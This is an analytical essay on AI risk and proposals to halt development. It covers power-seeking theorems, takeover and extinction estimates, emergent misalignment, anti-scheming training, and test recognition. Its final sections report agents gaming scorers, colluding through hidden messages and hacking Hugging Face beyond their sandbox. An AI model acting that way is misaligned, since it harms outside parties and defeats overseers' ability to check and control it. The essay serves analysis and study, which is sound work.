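This government will halt if it trusts its rival to halt, and build if it doesn't. Inspectors could therefore make an agreement possible without changing anyone's opinion of AI. But if the government put the risk at 5 percent, building while its rival halted would be worth +4.5, and it would want to cheat even if it trusted its rival. Only the threat of being caught and punished could then stop it from cheating. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend heavily on how dangerous the governments think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues concede that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop.

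### Delayed medicine

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A halt would delay those cures. Advocates of a halt reply that people could keep using existing models, and that narrow AI could still help develop drugs and diagnose disease. This would preserve some of the benefit, but people who expect a general superintelligence to cure aging won't accept narrow AI as a substitute.

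At the present rate, about 620 million people die in ten years. If a ten-year halt eliminated a 10 percent chance that everyone would be killed, it would save about 820 million lives on average. That is more than would be lost during the halt, even if superintelligence could have prevented all 620 million deaths. A twenty-year halt would lose more lives than it saved, because about 1.2 billion people would die during it. Superintelligence would not save everyone immediately, which strengthens the case for a halt, but the case is weaker if the halt fails to eliminate the danger. This count leaves out how many years each person loses, which Bostrom's calculation includes, and all the people who would never be born.

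### Who would hold the power?

Tracking chips, monitoring data centers and interviewing scientists under a treaty would give governments tools that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, one to ten people might control it. They would limit the treaty's powers by defining them narrowly, sharing them among countries and making their use transparent.

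The comparison is fair if the alternative to a treaty is a single winner. OpenAI hopes for many successful companies under common standards, which would spread power more widely than a council led by the United States and China. Whether that is realistic depends on how much more capable the first superintelligence would be than its competitors. The treaty's safeguards would also have to last as long as the treaty, possibly for decades and through many changes of government.

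### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable AI with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce an AI that now takes about 243 times as many, or 2.4 × 10²⁶. Sudden advances make this worse. Scher and colleagues say the design behind today's language models was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

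Yudkowsky's answer was to keep lowering the cap. But if it fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in a little over four years, and 16 chips can perform that many in about two weeks. Inspectors would soon have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues want to avoid that, so they would also ban the research. In the long run, the treaty therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

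Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to take effect before AI could automate AI research. Once it can, they say, governments would also have to control what people do with trained models, which would require more invasive inspections than their draft provides. They first published the proposal in November 2025, and less than a year later Amodei wrote that AI's help in building its successors was already the main reason for its faster progress. If he is right, part of the draft is already out of date, and the plan is less likely to work as written. Advocates of a halt can also take this as a reason to hurry, since every year of delay makes the task harder.

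### What governments have done

No major government has adopted a halt. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, and in September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But Miotti reports that his administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both for a time. The administration has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than the treaty MIRI wants.

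Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September, endorsed by several AI company employees. A milder bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would create voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams. The Sanders bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the incoming Democratic majority improves the chances of some AI law, though Trump could veto it.

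The British government has come closer to the advocates' view of the danger than to their call for a halt. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a tipping point. He cited a letter from the country's AI Security Institute, which believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it is "highly uncertain". The institute also sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

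IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards Burnham proposed: human control over AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how companies manage those risks, and a guarantee that the public benefits. None of these would prevent a company from building a superintelligence. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" based on them in November 2027, though he acknowledges that the world can't wait until then to act.

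## Whether most goals lead an AI to take power and kill people

Most people who call for a halt believe that a superintelligence would be hostile by default. That is true only if high intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, most other goals give a machine a reason to take power, and a machine that took power would go on to kill everyone. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true, and the argument for the last is the weakest.

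### Do smarter minds have kinder goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that a very intelligent mind could have almost any goal. Goertzel accepts this in theory, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and also show more warmth. He argues that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do because greater intelligence lets them empathize with creatures unlike themselves.

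Parental care could also explain the pattern, by producing the compassion and helping to produce the intelligence. Mammals nurse their young, so natural selection favored attachment, and a long childhood gives a large brain time to learn. Octopuses solve puzzles and escape from tanks, but they live mostly alone and often eat each other, while ants feed their nestmates despite having tiny brains.

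Human compassion has also widened unevenly. Many people give money to protect whales they will never see, while the same societies kill tens of billions of chickens a year. Intelligence probably makes wider compassion possible, since it's hard to sympathize with a creature whose suffering you can't recognize, but it doesn't make anyone compassionate.

Goertzel's better argument, which he made to Muehlhauser, is that nobody picks an AI's mind at random. Developers start from some version of human values and build systems to serve at least some humans, so he expects the resulting minds to come from a "very biased distribution". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that people defend orthogonality as a mere possibility, then use it as a claim about what is likely.

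This is a fair complaint, but a bias toward kind minds also has to be large enough. Suppose that for every mind that would treat people well, a trillion others would not. If developers' methods make the good ones a billion times more likely relative to the rest, the chance of getting one is still only about one in a thousand. Making them a trillion times more likely raises the chance to about even. The real figures depend on how people build the machines, so no one can work them out through philosophy.

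### The Maverick Nanny

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) criticizes the stories usually used to illustrate the danger. In one, programmers tell an AI to maximize human happiness, and it puts everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore finds it absurd that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity could believe this was what benevolence meant. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed something similar.

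Loosemore also argues that the AI would know its own reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. When its programmers protest that they never meant the drip, that is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. To carry on, the AI would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It can't consistently accept that doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself so that many weak considerations together determine what it does, as he thinks they do in people.

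Muehlhauser gave Hibbard the standard reply, that understanding a value is different from having it. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs. It would know that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it wouldn't care, because they never made it want what they want. An AI has a reason to correct false predictions, since they get in the way of its goal, but someone's regret over setting that goal gives it no such reason to correct the goal itself.

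Loosemore makes a stronger argument about AIs that check with their programmers. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve of its plans. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. An AI whose goal is to get their informed consent in advance wouldn't. But the programmers would have to give it that goal and not a similar one, such as hearing them say yes.

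Today's systems make an AI that takes requests too literally, like a genie, much less plausible than it was in 2014. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. It replied that it would not infect anyone, because the point of a cure is to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to act, because it gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation.

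So Loosemore's argument works against a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but it doesn't touch one that understands them and wants something else.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two ways. They reduce the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In the first premise, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid, so they try using each meaning throughout.

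Müller and Cannon see no reason to expect a superintelligence to keep an absurd goal. They argue that if a machine has general intelligence, it can think about whether its goals are worth pursuing. People often do this, and sometimes change their goals as a result. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why they should.

If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it may not be dangerous. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is superhuman in this sense and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a much better version that can do this. Under the theory of default hostility, this version can think "I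 should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They call it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could consider every thought on the list, including whether to change its goal, but it would need a standard for deciding, and its only standard is its present goal. An AI that wants paperclips would therefore nearly always go on wanting them, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot refuses to value checkers.

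Häggström describes an exception in which an AI would change its own goal. A stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal only because this results in more paperclips.

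Müller and Cannon would be right if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent machine could discover it, and anyone who discovered it would feel compelled to obey it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if they held, people might not be safe. Häggström borrows an example from Bostrom in which pleasure is the only thing that matters. The machine would then have a moral reason to turn as much matter as possible, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

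Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that the machine has a single stable goal by which it judges everything else, which is part of what he set out to defend. People don't seem to work like this, and a trained network may not either. A machine with many loosely connected motives might revise them as it reflected on the conflicts between them. That would undermine the argument that it must keep its goal, whether the goal is good or bad. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that such reflection might lead to any of several stable goals, in which case developers would have to choose a starting point that leads to a good one.

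### Why most goals favor staying on

A strange goal is dangerous only if it gives the machine a reason to take power. Omohundro's chess robot had such a reason, but a single example can't show that most goals give a machine one. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a theorem relevant to this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

A simplified version uses a small decision tree. A machine can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one final state, Off, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in any of three others, A, B or C. Its goal gives each final state a different score, and the machine heads for the one with the highest. If the scores are random, each of the four states is equally likely to score highest, so the machine stays on under three quarters of the possible goals. If staying on led to 999 final states instead of three, the machine would stay on under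 99.9 percent of possible goals.

The machine would stay on even if it didn't value survival, because it probably couldn't achieve its main goal if it were turned off.

The theorem holds whatever the scores are. Take any goal that ranks Off highest and swap Off's score with A's. The new goal favors staying on, and the same happens if you swap with B or C instead. So for every goal that favors shutdown, there are three that favor staying on. Turner and colleagues originally proved that at least half of the shuffled versions of any goal favor avoiding shutdown in environments like this one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that minimum to three quarters for a small example and showed that the tendency can get stronger as the number of options grows.

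Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a machine in state *s*, the formula is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the present state and *V*(*s*) is the greatest total reward the machine could get from now on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the machine values later rewards compared with earlier ones. The average is over all the goals it might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the present reward, which the machine can't change, and the fraction in front turns the total into a rate per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that is off has a power of ½, the average of one random number, while a machine that can still choose among three final states has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three.

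They apply the idea to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If the player is about to run into a ghost, one move leads to a single "game over" state and the others lead to thousands of possible futures. Most ways of scoring those futures favor staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with winning the game.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such machines would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else. They say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense leads a machine to disempower others. The theorem also covers only machines that choose perfectly, in worlds with a limited number of states. Real training produces machines that choose imperfectly, and the real world is much messier, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

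### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the theorem supports a much weaker claim than the case for catastrophe requires. It shows that power would help a machine achieve many different goals, but not that the machine would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity for good. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

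How much an AI must care about people to leave them in charge depends on how much it could gain by taking over. Suppose an AI values each galaxy it could use at 1 and the loss of human freedom at −1,000. It will leave people in charge if taking over would gain it only a few hundred galaxies, but not if it would gain a billion. An AI whose goal is easy to satisfy has much less to gain. Bostrom's AI that makes 32 paperclips would want more resources to check its count, but even a faint concern for people could outweigh that tiny gain in certainty. The danger is therefore greatest from an AI that always has a use for more resources and cares very little or not at all about people.

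Thorstad also changes the theorem's example by replacing the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has ten final states, it contains ten of the thirteen in the small tree above, and the same theorem now implies that most goals favor going there. Either developers could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sensible machine would treat Dreamland's states as much alike. In the second case, the number of final states a choice can lead to depends partly on how somebody decided to divide up the world.

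A defender of the theorem can answer that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to real goals. A machine that stays on can cure diseases, build factories or win at chess, while nearly everything it could do in Dreamland has the same result. This is a good answer, but it relies on knowing something about which goals machines will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

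In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He did not find that it would generally tend to seek resources or improve itself, and he concluded that his results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

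Turner and colleagues' own work gives some support to that last point. They suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Destroying humanity is even harder to undo. But a robot might lock the vase in a cupboard, and a machine keeping its options open might confine people in the same way.

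*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange motives would be a problem in an AI that pushed extremely hard toward long-term goals, but denies that anyone has to build one. Developers could aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which could have somewhat odd motives without causing a disaster. This is a reasonable aim, but many customers want an AI that can run a project for weeks and overcome obstacles. Developers who sell such agents have to make them persist at long tasks without giving them long-term ambitions of their own.

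### The dispute over counting

Many arguments about dangerous AI are based on counting possible goals. The premise is that more goals are bad than good, or that more goals favor power than don't, and the conclusion is that training will probably produce a goal from the larger group. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticized the argument that many different goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and seize power later, so training will probably produce an AI that does this.

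They answered with a parallel argument whose conclusion is plainly false. Suppose a network has learned to label a set of photographs as cats or dogs, and is then shown 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with the labels it learned, and only one is entirely correct. An argument based on this count would conclude that the network should do no better than chance on the new photographs. But networks usually label most new photographs correctly, because training strongly favors some solutions over others.

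Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of the numbers inside a network, which training adjusts, rather than the patterns of behavior they produce. A simple pattern can result from an enormous number of settings and a complicated one from very few. By this count, it is no surprise that a network learns to tell cats from dogs. One could then ask whether more settings produce an AI with good goals or one that only pretends to have them.

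That repairs the method, but nobody knows how to do the count for goals, so the method can't yet support a confident forecast. Belrose and Pope's objection also applies to the power-seeking theorem when people use it to predict what trained AIs will want. Most shuffled versions of a goal may favor avoiding shutdown, but training doesn't produce goals by shuffling them. Thorstad similarly argues that an AI acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them.

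The title of Belrose and Pope's essay still goes too far if it suggests there is nothing to worry about. Networks do well on new photographs that resemble the ones they were trained on, but no AI has been in a position to overpower humanity, so developers can only simulate that situation in training. Several goals may fit everything an AI did in training and lead to different behavior only later. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

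He notes that the agent was very simple, and expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. But the agent had also learned a goal closely connected with its reward. This counts equally against the hope that training will produce exactly the intended goal and the assumption that the goal could be anything at all.

### Would it bother to spare us?

Nate Soares considered what an AI would do after taking power if its goal had little to do with people, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, published on LessWrong in April 2023. He repeated the older argument about resources, and added that people might build a rival superintelligence if the AI left them alone. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied that keeping people alive would take so few resources that an AI might spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly.

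The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect all of it would therefore give up less than a billionth by leaving the Earth its share. If it could also use the other stars in the galaxy, the cost would be billions of times smaller again. Write *c* for the fraction of its resources that sparing people would cost, and *w* for the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value of everything it could do with those resources. If its goal benefits equally from each additional unit of resources, it will spare people when

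*w* > *c*.

With *c* below a billionth, a very small *w* is enough. Christiano thought AIs might well have that much concern for people, because humans show at least a little concern for weaker creatures and developers train AIs on what humans write and do.

Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that an AI would not have a reason to spare people just because it would give up little by doing so. He gave the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune, yet Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who asks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the small sacrifice would be reason enough, but Christiano's argument also requires the AI to care about people, if only a trillionth as much as it cares about everything else.

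Soares doubted that an AI would have even this much kindness by default. It might care slightly about something connected with people without caring whether actual people lived as they wished. It might then replace people with similar creatures that are easier to please. Somewhat similarly, humans are fond of dogs but have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. Soares's argument resembles the argument that value is fragile, but many different attitudes toward people would be enough to keep them alive. An AI might, for example, want to study people or keep some of them as a curiosity.

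The calculation changes if people can still fight back. Suppose killing everyone would raise an AI's chance of taking over from 98 to 99 percent. By sparing people, it would then give up about a hundredth of everything it hopes to gain, more than twenty million times what it would give up by leaving them their sunlight. An AI might care enough about people to spare them once they were defeated, but not nearly enough to spare them while they could still switch it off. Christiano also thought that many people could die in a struggle for control, so his argument is most reassuring about what happens after an AI has won.

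Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill roughly half of humanity on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. The AI might kill people because doing so helped it take over, or its industry might later expand until the Earth was uninhabitable. He saw a smaller danger that the AI would actively want to harm people. But keeping people alive would take few of the AI's resources, and it might have some reason to do so.

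Those two figures imply that a takeover that does not end in extinction still kills about a third of people on average, or some 2.7 billion. The estimate is Greenblatt's judgment, and he described his notes as very speculative. He also thought that moderate disagreements about the number of deaths should have little effect on what people do now, since they have ample reason to prevent a takeover either way.

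### When everyone does not die

If Greenblatt is right, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover should put the chance of extinction from a takeover at about 5 percent. Extinction would then be one of several likely results of losing control, but not the most likely one. People who use "extinction" to mean any takeover by AI overstate what their arguments show.

Some outcomes are hard to classify as extinction. Soares allowed that an AI might store copies of human minds in case distant aliens would pay for them. Everyone's body would be dead, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, and the copied people would have no control over who bought them. Moravec, who hoped to leave his own body behind, might still say that the people had survived.

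## Whether training gives an AI lasting good values

Christiano's argument that an AI might spare humanity depends on the AI caring about people at least a little, and most plans for a friendly superintelligence depend on it caring a great deal. Developers hope that training can produce this concern and that the concern will last as their systems grow more capable. They can test this only on today's models, which are much weaker than the ones people fear.

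### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave a language model extra training in writing code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Most of the hostility disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so the code did not produce the effect by itself. One explanation is that a language model learns to infer what sort of person wrote a text, because this helps it predict the next words. Someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning is probably untrustworthy in other ways, unlike someone teaching a course. If bad code changes the model's inference about the author it is imitating, its answers will change on every subject. A rival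 explanation is that the adjustments that help the model write bad code also happen to alter unrelated behavior.

Experiments in the same paper mostly favor the explanation about authors. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and researchers can strengthen or remove patterns in them. The researchers found a small group of patterns that were common to bad training on four unrelated subjects and that existed in the model before any of that training. Blocking these patterns during the bad training prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to an untouched model caused it. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. That makes sense if the data are evidence about someone's character, since a person who gives harmful advice on one subject may be ignorant, but a person who gives it on several is probably malicious.

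Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such patterns in four openly available models. Bad training strengthened patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. They could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time by strengthening a single pattern. They could also bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

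These models seem to have picked up their bad behavior from human writing, which also contains plenty of decent characters, and researchers have found ways to strengthen and weaken that behavior. In this they are not much like Omohundro's chess robot, which does harm in pursuit of a goal no human would have. But a powerful AI that behaved like a fictional villain would be no safer than one whose goal was to make paperclips. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also found that editing the network after the bad training left the underlying disposition in place. So a model that gives normal answers again may still have whatever produced the bad ones.

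*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining these results through human-like personas. It argues that such explanations depend heavily on particular training sets, and that researchers should look for general principles of how models extend what they learn. This caution is useful because sounding like a villain does not show that a model has a villain's ambitions.

Misaligned models also answer some questions much worse than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules to teach a model the narrow task without causing the broad misconduct. They found no strong run that learned the task as well and behaved better. But the model's internal activity before this training helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. If that works for other kinds of training, developers might be able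 to foresee some unwanted effects, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider practically impossible.

In all these experiments, researchers chose bad training material on purpose. Anthropic's November 2025 study came closer to something that could happen by accident. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, sometimes against the people overseeing it. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct didn't appear. The result resembles that of the experiment with the security course, because permission changes what cheating implies about the cheater. Giving permission helps only if developers suspect beforehand what their training might reward by mistake.

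### Training against covert misconduct

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, tried to train misconduct out of AI models. Their concern was scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. Because nobody can observe scheming directly, they counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

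They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and deception, and tell the model to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply. Other researchers independently built the tests, which covered more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The results come from OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025):

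| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows are encouraging for training good values, because the models applied the principles to situations they had not practiced. The third row is less encouraging. OpenAI measured it differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the training cut deception by only about half in conversations much like those people really have with ChatGPT.

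The models may also have recognized the tests. When researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove the thought that it was being tested, it took more covert actions, and when they added the thought, it took fewer. The training itself made models more likely to recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 13 percent of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognizes a test. If *s* is the share of tests it recognizes, researchers will observe misconduct in

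(1 − *s*) × 13%

of their tests. Raising *s* from zero to 97 percent would cut the observed rate from 13 percent to about 0.4 percent without improving the model's conduct in the real world at all. OpenAI suggests only that recognition could explain some of the reduction, but nobody knows how much.

Even without this problem, a model that has stopped scheming would look the same to an observer as one that has learned to hide it better. The researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the models' reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning is legible and reflects why the model acts as it does.

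Nobody had told or trained the models in the study to resist the new training, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo calls "the easy non-adversarial case" in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the method significantly reduces covert actions but does not eliminate them. If a model had a 0.4 percent chance of a covert action in each of 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one would be 98 percent. That is tolerable when the covert action is a false claim to have finished some work, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems for which a single failure could cause human extinction.

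### AI that repairs other models

Hopes for AI-assisted alignment research depend on AI systems finding better fixes than people can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a search could last 48 hours.

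They scored a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before)/(1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.40 to 0.91 on an honesty test, for example, would have closed 85 percent of the gap. The agents had to improve a model on three to five tests at once, and the improvements were multiplied together, so a method that left any one test unimproved got zero. Chen and colleagues also hid one test per fault from the agents, and models treated with the leading method did better than the untreated model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

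Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds because the 28 humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The automated researchers' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two figures as a direct comparison.

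The repairs may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. All ten repaired models scored lower on this, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. These drops were within the margin of error, but the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Another experiment is closer to the plan of having each AI help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced a version that scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This suggests that an AI can help align a slightly more capable model, at least when people already know how to measure the faults. It doesn't show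 that a chain of such steps would reach superintelligence with good values intact.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. None of the results Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. But they note that their agents did not try very hard to avoid getting caught, and that a more determined one could manipulate the tests. They also have not checked whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks. This matters because developers would keep training a model on difficult work after aligning it.

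### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents had a real opportunity to do something they had recognized as wrong. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

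Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up, and discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

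The agents mainly looked for clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to mark their impossible tasks as passed. Some also tried to tamper with records of their work, apparently to fool the scorer rather than people.

According to the August investigation by Wijk and colleagues, agents realized that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside the scope of their work, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent called it malicious and refused. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking. The investigation contradicts the claim about what the agents knew, though they do not seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

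Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 percent took part in it. That rate is a better measure of how these models behaved when they had both the opportunity and encouragement from others than the 700's small share of all agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but most of the others never found the board.

Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which is hard to explain if each one only wanted a high score for itself. OpenAI gives a plausible explanation in its technical report. It had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and they seem to have extended the habit to agents they were never supposed to interact with. That cooperation helped produce an attack, even though cooperation is normally a good trait.

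Training had also rewarded misconduct directly. In one case, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that such cheating and attempts to reach systems outside the assigned task both became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its figures support the part about impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

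The rest of that description is harder to accept. OpenAI itself reported that agents began leaving each other messages during training in May and had broken into one of the company's internal systems by late June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Impossible tasks also aren't rare outside a laboratory, since customers often ask for things that can't be done as specified.

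OpenAI has better evidence than this test that its products are safer. In preliminary experiments after the attack, giving the models the instructions and software customers normally use cut their tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. That is a large improvement, but the network was the same in both cases. The models behaved well when reminded to stay within bounds, which isn't the same as having values that would keep them there. People also behave better when the rules are clear, but most don't need a reminder not to break into another company.

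Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5 percent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

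### The same facts, read two ways

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests. Optimists can point out that the tests caught a problem before the public could use the model, while pessimists can reply that two months of lessons from the Hugging Face attack had not been enough to make the model fit for release.

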